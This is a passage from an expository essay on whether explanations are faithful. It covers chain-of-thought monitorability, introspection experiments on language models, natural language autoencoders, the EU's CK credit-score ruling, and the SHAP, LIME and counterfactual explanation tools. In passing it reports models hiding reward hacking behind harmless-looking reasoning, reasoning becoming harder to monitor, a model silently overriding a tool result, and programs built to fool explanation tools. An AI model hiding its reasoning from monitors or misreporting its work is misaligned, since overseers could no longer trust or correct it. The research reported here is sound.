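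They also offer reasons to expect such failures. A model runs many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps. The model may reach the same answer by several routes, perhaps recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 while also calculating the square root. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12, so the written step apparently didn't affect the answer. Such tests need care, because deleting a line leaves a text that the model would be unlikely to write itself. If the answer changes, the unusual text may be the reason, rather than the loss of the step.

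Many researchers nonetheless treat the text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on them as accounts of a model's internal computation, either in their methods or in arguments about safety. Fourteen of the 35 papers on medicine did so. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers, mostly from excerpts, so the overall percentage is approximate, but they checked the medical papers more thoroughly.

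### When the written steps do part of the work

Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results. A model normally produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there.

Suppose a puzzle hides a coin under one of five cups and then lists 60 swaps. Each position of the coin depends on the one before. A model that can't follow all 60 swaps internally can write down where the coin is after each one. If a tester changes "cup 2" to "cup 3" halfway through these notes, the model should continue from cup 3. If it does, the notes are one of the causes of the answer, so they must contain some information about how the model reached it.

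This is the best reply to Barez and colleagues, and there is evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to evade a monitor (a person or program that reads the reasoning and looks for misbehaviour). It also cites Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who calculated limits on how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down. Baker and colleagues found chains of thought in which models revealed that they were cheating on their tasks to get higher scores.

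The reply also explains why planted-cue tests give such poor results. A hint that the answer is C makes a question easier, and a model can copy it without writing out any steps. The square root of 144 is a similarly easy question. These tests mostly show what happens when a model doesn't need its chain of thought, so they may be a poor guide to long calculations. Barez and colleagues cite one finding that is harder to dismiss in this way. On difficult competition maths problems, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps in their reasoning and still gave the correct solution.

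*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found something similar with school mathematics. Models often gave correct answers with invalid reasoning, and did so more often on harder problems. This is some evidence against the idea that harder problems force models to rely on their written steps, since bad steps might then be expected to produce wrong answers. It doesn't rule the idea out, because models may still be able to solve some harder problems internally, and a chain of thought with one invalid step may contain others that the model used.

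A chain of thought can leave out a cause of the model's answer even when the model needs to write it to reach that answer. Imagine a model that scores job applications by adding up years of experience, qualifications and test results. It may need to write out the sums, and a tester could show that changing a written figure changes the score. But the model could also give lower marks to applicants with foreign names without writing any steps to do so, and the chain of thought need not mention this bias.

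Text can also help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Researchers have trained models to solve problems better by writing rows of dots before the answer. The dots give the model more computation, but a reader learns nothing from them. Other researchers found that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning could do about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Better performance with a chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model follows the steps a reader sees. These models were specially trained, however, so the results don't show that ordinary chains of thought are meaningless.

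Barez and colleagues accept much of the reply and suggest judging faithfulness task by task, which seems right. If tests show that a model can't do a task without a chain of thought, and that changing a step changes the result, there is good reason to treat that step as part of how the model reached its answer. Without such tests, a chain of thought doesn't establish how the model produced the result.

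### What newer models can do without writing

The acknowledgement rates of 25% and 39% come from models released in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about models in late 2026. Much of the newer research measures monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what they can observe, such as its chain of thought. This is a looser standard than faithfulness, because a text can reveal a plan to cheat and still misdescribe most of the reasoning.

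OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be more so. This fits the necessity reply, which holds that a model's written reasoning is informative when the model needs it to do the task. But the reply applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

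In November 2026, Wang and colleagues studied what drives this change. Their OpenAI report, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, uses two indirect measures, which are how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how far it can control what appears in its chain of thought (controllability).

The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text in initial training, and also with some changes to their design. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write an accurate account of how it solved it, but it no longer has to.

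draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning. The post mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which sends information through the same layers several times. Such a design would allow more steps before each token and so reduce the need to write them down. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute also found in its own tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

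Training can also make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a chain of thought to contain as much information as possible about the output that follows. The method doesn't tell the model which behaviour a monitor is looking for, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. On three sets of tests, it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict from the text. By contrast, when Baker and colleagues penalised models for bad reasoning, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

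A chain of thought can predict a model's answer without explaining it. For example, one containing only the words "I am going to answer C" would predict the answer perfectly but give no reason for it.

### How far the comparison with confabulation goes

In a planted-cue test, as in the experiments on shoppers and students, a known cause changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out. The explanations probably also have a similar source, because a model learns from text full of the everyday theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people rely on.

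The comparison is weaker on sincerity, which is part of what makes an account a confabulation. The stocking shoppers seemed sincere, because they were surprised to be asked about position, but Grassi's experiments showed that even people may give reasons for a choice they know they didn't make.

Several things could be happening inside a model when it doesn't mention a hint, and the acknowledgement rate would be the same in each case. The model may contain no usable information that the hint affected its answer, much as P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow scene. It may contain that information but leave it out because training favoured reasoning that looks independent. Or the concept of belief may not apply to the model at all.

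Lindsey and colleagues call the model's invented calculator "bullshitting" rather than "confabulation", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. This term doesn't require the model to be sincere, but it does imply that the model is indifferent to the truth. Their diagram shows no calculation behind the answer, but that isn't evidence of indifference.

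Another option is to define the terms by what a system does. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) calls an explanation grounded if the mechanism it describes matches the changes that researchers can measure, whether or not the system has any inner experience. In his experiments on compilers, which translate source code into computer instructions, language models often chose changes that worked but gave coherent, incorrect explanations of why. Those explanations were about the compiler, not the models' own processing, but the same approach would work for both.

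"Confabulation" could also be defined this way, without reference to belief or awareness. It would then mean little more than a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which is all the planted-cue tests establish. To justify using the word in its stronger sense, researchers would need evidence of what information the model has about its own processing while it writes the explanation.

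## Testing whether language models can report their internal states

Researchers can test whether a language model has information about its own processing by altering that processing and checking whether the model's reports change to match. They usually alter it by changing the model's activations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, set out conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective:

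- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the model did not infer the report from its own visible text.

A language model's report that it is a language model is accurate, but ungrounded if the model produces it only because it was trained to. If a model has just written three sentences about the sea, its report that it is thinking about the sea fails the third condition, because anyone who read those sentences could say the same.

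Lindsey's fourth condition, which is harder to test, is that the model must register its state internally before reporting it. To see why this is needed, suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin a natural reply, "I am thinking about", and continue with "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey has no direct evidence that any model meets this condition, so he asks questions that a mere tendency to write a word would not answer, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought.

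In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model writes a sentence and then judges its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. As a control, other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, adds the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result back while the model was doing something else:

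altered activations = ordinary activations + strength × (activations for "bread" − average for other words)

Lindsey told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before naming the concept, named it correctly, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when he used the best layer and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one.

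Lindsey checked whether the injections made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. He repeated them with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. He also checked whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it mention the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt allowed the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

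Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other Claude models did worse, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models trained only to predict text detected injected thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms. The ability therefore seems to depend on later training, though Lindsey could not tell which part of that training mattered.

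The models still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", one model output a denial of any injected thought, followed by a remark that the ocean was calm. Successful answers often included details that nobody could check, such as how artificial the thought felt. Lindsey's evidence supports the claims that the models detected the injection and named the concept, but the other details may be confabulated. The results also don't show that the models are conscious of anything, since "detecting" an injection here means only that their answers depend on it in the right way.

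### A word the model did not choose

In the choice-blindness experiments, people often explained an outcome they had not chosen as if they had chosen it. Lindsey created a similar situation by inserting a word into a model's answer, which the model then processed as part of its own earlier output.

In one experiment, a researcher showed a language model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, most people who received the wrong photograph accepted it as their own choice.

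Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. It said it had meant to use the word and gave a reason for thinking of it. In the bread example, the reason was so odd that the model then withdrew it, but in another example the model confidently gave a plausible reason.

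The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model cannot have been judging only from the text. Its answer also depended on activations from before the forced word, which normally carry information about what it was going to say. Two controls support this, since neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting "bread" after the forced word had the same effect. The model probably didn't misread the sentence as being about bread either, because in a related experiment Opus 4.1 could copy out a sentence correctly and name a concept that Lindsey had injected while it read.

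This is good evidence that the model uses a private record to judge whether a word was its own. That judgement is ordinarily right, but it is wrong when someone has tampered with the record. The model's reason for saying "bread" is wrong in both cases, because the word was there only because Lindsey inserted it.

The parallel with choice blindness is therefore incomplete. The card trick changed which photograph people were handed but not their memory of choosing, whereas Lindsey's injection changed something closer to the memory itself, as if an experimenter had made a participant remember wanting the other face.

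The mechanism may also be quite narrow. Lindsey suggests that the model may be checking how likely the word was, given its earlier activations. Such a check would help a model notice when users have written part of its response for it, a common way of getting round its safety training. The check worked best with injections just over halfway through the model's layers, whereas the model was best at reporting thoughts injected about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

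### Reporting trained preferences

Injecting a word tests whether a model can report a passing state, but people usually want to know why a model decided something. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models randomly chosen preferences to test whether the models could report why they made their decisions.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, for example choosing flats for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for flats. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

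The researchers then gave the models new choices and worked out the weights they were using, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. These weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also asked the models about new characters for whom they had learned no special preferences. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. The reports in the first row come from the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices.

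| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models scored near zero, so common sense cannot explain the accuracy for the trained preferences. It could explain more of the accuracy for ordinary preferences, since an outsider might also guess what a character would want in a cereal. The best scores come close to the 0.80 that people reached in the first study of homes, but Plunkett and colleagues did not include observers who saw the models' choices.

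They don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have trained it to report that Macbeth cares about low ceilings, without the report depending on the process that makes the choice. The reports would still be accurate and useful, but they and the choices would be separate effects of the same training. To test for grounding, a researcher could alter the weights inside the model after training and see whether its reports changed too.

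### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of it. The questions were about the first model's answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the answer's second letter would be or whether it would be an even number. They trained both models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict how it would behave on new sets of questions.

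A model usually predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were about 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour, although the researchers had not told it about the change.

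The models needed training to predict their own behaviour well. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the trained models still failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write.

A model asked to predict the second letter of its answer might silently work out the answer and then report that letter. Similarly, a person can imagine a menu and predict that she would order the fish without knowing why she prefers it. This method gives the model an advantage over an observer, but it shows only what the model would do. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

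Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another problem with testing whether a model predicts itself better than another model does. If the two models differ in training and design, the first may do better only because the second is too different from it. A fair test would use a second model nearly identical to the first.

Researchers tested 21 language models with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's internal preference is easy to measure because the model gives each sentence a probability. If it gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks", it prefers the first. They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and compared its answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers their training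 started from.

The models usually recognised the grammatical sentence by either method, but the two methods agreed only weakly. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers allowed for this similarity, they found no extra match between a model's answers and its own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

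Song and colleagues used a stricter control than Binder and colleagues, but they tested models without special training, and Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly before training. The experiment in which a model's predictions shifted to match a change in its behaviour is harder to explain by similarity, because the versions before and after the change were closely related. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models may have little ability to report on their knowledge of grammar and still learn to predict some of their own short answers.

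### Detecting a change and knowing what changed

In Lindsey's experiment, a model had to detect an injected concept and name it. But injecting a concept makes the model more likely to write about it, so the model may name it correctly without having recognised it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried to separate detecting from naming by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models.

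Both models detected injections much more often than they named the injected concept. At the best layer for detection, Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Qwen3-235B reached 53.9% for detection but no more than 13.9% for naming at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the few trials without one.

Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and three quarters were "apple", which was also Llama's most common one. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, they would probably have made more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their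 own judgements.

A further experiment supports the separation between detecting an injected concept and naming it. The researchers put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply, which had been only "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved less than naming. When the reply contained the word but nothing had been injected, the models still reported no injected thought.

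A yes on any one trial is weak evidence that a model has detected an injected thought. At many layers, an injection made the models just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that they had. At a layer where this problem was smaller, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so there seems to be a real effect.

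*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that a model can identify what changed. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal that weakened before the output. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

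The researchers measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the concepts were equally common, perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits, so with the document the answers carried roughly a third of the information needed. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the model more likely to name the right concept without recognising it. This could explain the result, although random noise can't.

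Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller models could not even detect changes to their own processing. He altered parts of each model while it worked on ordinary test questions, then asked it whether anything had changed. The models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in the two models he tested this way, a simple statistical classifier detected the changes from the activations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%. A model he had trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

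The activations therefore contained the information, but it did not reach the answer, somewhat as the snow scene was present in P.S.'s brain but missing from his explanation. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion, and he made different kinds of changes. His result shows that the ability is not general, but it doesn't overturn the positive findings in larger models.

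### Putting activations into words

If the information is in the activations, researchers may do better to read it there than to ask the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to do this in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. A verbalizer takes the activations at one point in a text and writes a short description.
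2. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The researchers score the result by comparing it with a system that always guesses the average activations:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of guessing the average)

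If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstructor's error is 30, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer reads the activations of the model under study from outside, so this is not introspection. Its descriptions can still be wrong. Activations also contain a good deal of information about the nearby text, so a verbalizer could mostly be rewriting that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Verbalizers not trained on these versions of the models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying alone can't explain that, although the verbalizers might have guessed the word from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and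 colleagues, 2026) found that the method usually still works after the model under study is lightly retrained. It got noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested.

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that successful rebuilding shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that the description is true. Two people can use "where the doctor lives" to identify the same house even if the doctor moved out years ago. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could share a false description in the same way.

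The way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the system gives this objection some force. Some early versions, trained without special preparation, wrote garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Its descriptions may sound like thoughts partly because Claude wrote the examples that way.

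The researchers have evidence that doesn't rely on the score. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line differently, usually with "mouse" or "house". Translating descriptions into French lowered the rebuilding score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not passing information in a hidden code.

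These results show that the ordinary meaning of the words matters, but not that every claim is true. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often included the claim that the model thought it was being tested, even when it had written nothing of the kind. This claim appeared less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might represent how artificial a prompt looks, rather than a belief that the model is being tested. More realistic prompts would reduce either one.

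Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often include false claims about the text the model is reading, and that further training did little to reduce such errors. One description of a passage on Korean history named a source the passage never mentioned. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were also more reliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the same problem could affect claims about a model's reasoning, which are harder to check. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

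In one such case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate trace of its processing, like the one for 36 + 59, confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The trace supports their account of where 491 came from, but it can't show whether "deception" was the right word.

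## A refused phone contract: explanation tools and the legal right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set out what an explanation of such a decision has to contain.

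### The explanation that CK received

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the court found that she couldn't tell from this how the company had arrived at the score.

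Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more. CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the council decided that the company had already done enough, so she challenged that decision before Vienna's Administrative Court.

That court saw clear signs that the company's account was wrong as well as lacking in detail. The score the company had sent CK showed that her credit was very good, but she had been refused because of a profile in which she was rated as unable to pay €10 a month. The company's explanation didn't even fit the refusal, whereas most unfaithful explanations do fit the outcome, as P.S.'s story about the chicken shed fitted the shovel.

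The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court worried that a company could otherwise send people false information without anyone noticing. It asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

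### What the Court of Justice decided

The case turned on three passages of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data:

- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about what those decisions mean for them.
- Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company may make them because a contract requires it or the person has agreed, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.
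- Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Lawyers had argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and a preamble does not create rights by itself. The Court of Justice held that the right does exist, because someone who can't understand why an automated decision went against her can't effectively contest it.

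The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The company also can't refuse because the calculation is complicated. The expert's list would therefore not have been enough without a plain account of what the formula did with CK's data.

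The judges suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but they left that decision to the Vienna court. They also held that if the score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company had to explain how it had reached the latter.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The ruling doesn't guarantee that CK can verify the explanation herself, but an authority or court with access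 to the protected material would be well placed to verify it for her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's newer AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems include those that assess creditworthiness, but not those that only detect financial fraud.

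Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whom a bank employee refused after looking at a score. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and CK already had that right under the GDPR. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly for this reason.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 86 applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The natural reading is that nobody can use Article 86 to challenge a credit score before then, although the Act doesn't state this explicitly. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* also give December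 2027 as the start of the obligations for these systems. The reasons given for the delay in the amending law, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, are late technical standards and national authorities that member states had not yet set up.

According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender that keeps using an older scoring system without significantly changing its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

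BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CK ruling should guide how courts read Article 86, because both laws give people information so that they can use their other rights. This is plausible, but BEUC is campaigning for a strong right, and no ruling has settled the question. Courts could also read "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 as requiring less than an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

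### Three ways to explain one score

Neither law specifies how a company should explain a model that is too complex for people to understand. Many scoring models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and even their developers can't follow the whole calculation. Researchers have built tools meant to explain such a model by running it on altered data.

Suppose a program scores applicants on their income and late payments, and refuses anyone below 35. A woman scores 30. A tester replaces each input with the value for a typical applicant to see how it affected her score.

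| | Typical late payments | Her late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | 50 | 40 |
| Her income | 60 | 30 |

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between her score and the typical score among the inputs. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP starts from the typical score, before using any of her inputs, then adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. These changes can depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

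If her income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60. If it comes second, it lowers the score from 40 to 30. So

income = ½ × [(60 − 50) + (30 − 40)] = 0

late payments = ½ × [(40 − 50) + (30 − 60)] = −20

The sum is right, since 50 + 0 − 20 = 30. But income had two opposite effects, which cancel out in the average. Her income would have helped her if she had a typical payment record, but it hurt her given the record she had. Perhaps well-paid people who paid late had been especially likely to default in the past. A different program that ignored income, and gave 50 for a typical payment record and 30 for hers, would produce the same SHAP values.

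Ten inputs can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the software usually takes shortcuts or samples some of the orders.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses a simple formula to approximate how a program behaves around a single decision. The formula is usually a sum with one weight for each input. To find it, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the program on each, and chooses the formula that best matches the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble her original data.

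To keep the arithmetic short, this example runs LIME on only the four cases in the table. The two cases that differ from hers in one input get a quarter of the weight of her own case, and the typical applicant gets a sixteenth. The best-fitting formula then gives her income −6 and her late payments −26. With equal weights, it gives 0 and −20, the same as SHAP. Whether LIME shows her income counting against her therefore depends on weights that someone has to choose.

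A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such explanations in 2017 to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works internally. A computer searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision. In this example, a typical payment record would have raised her score to 60 and a typical income would have raised it to 40, and either would have been enough to get her the contract.

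So SHAP gives income a value of 0, although a different income would have got the applicant accepted. Both results are correct, because SHAP divides up a difference between two scores, while the counterfactual identifies what would have changed the decision. An applicant who read "income: 0" would probably conclude, wrongly, that her income had made no difference.

### When the tools disagree or miss something

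These tools can expose a program's faults. Ribeiro and his colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to rely on the snow. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the program before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards.

Different tools often give different explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, and sometimes on whether an input counted for or against the result. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them.

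Some disagreement between explanation tools is harmless, because the tools measure different things. Disagreement is a bigger problem when a company can choose whichever tool makes its program look best.

A tool can also attribute part of a score to an input that the program never uses. One version of SHAP fills a gap with values that usually go with the data it already has, rather than with a typical value. Suppose a program looks only at income, a typical applicant scores 50 and a man with a low income scores 40. If everyone in his postcode has the same low income, his postcode is enough to predict a score of 40. This version of SHAP then gives −5 to his income and −5 to his postcode. The result correctly reflects what his postcode reveals about his score, but it is a poor guide to what the program did.

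Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a company could deliberately hide its program's use of an input from both tools. LIME and SHAP run the program on artificial data, which often looks unlike any real person's data. The researchers built programs that could tell the difference. One judged real criminal defendants purely by race, but ignored race when the data looked artificial. The tools' explanations then often ranked harmless inputs above race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The study doesn't show that any company has done this, but it does show that a harmless-looking explanation from these tools doesn't prove that a program is free of discrimination.

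In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, whose values add up to the difference in the model's output. If a model can be reasonably complicated, these values may be no better than a coin toss for predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. The two programs with identical SHAP values of 0 and −20 are a small example, since only one reversed its refusal when income changed.

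A counterfactual avoids this problem because it comes from running the real program on the changed data, so anyone with access can check it by running the program again. But it can leave a great deal out. Many different changes would usually reverse a decision, and a company can choose which to mention. A lender whose program penalises certain postcodes could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

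### Rudin's case for models that people can read

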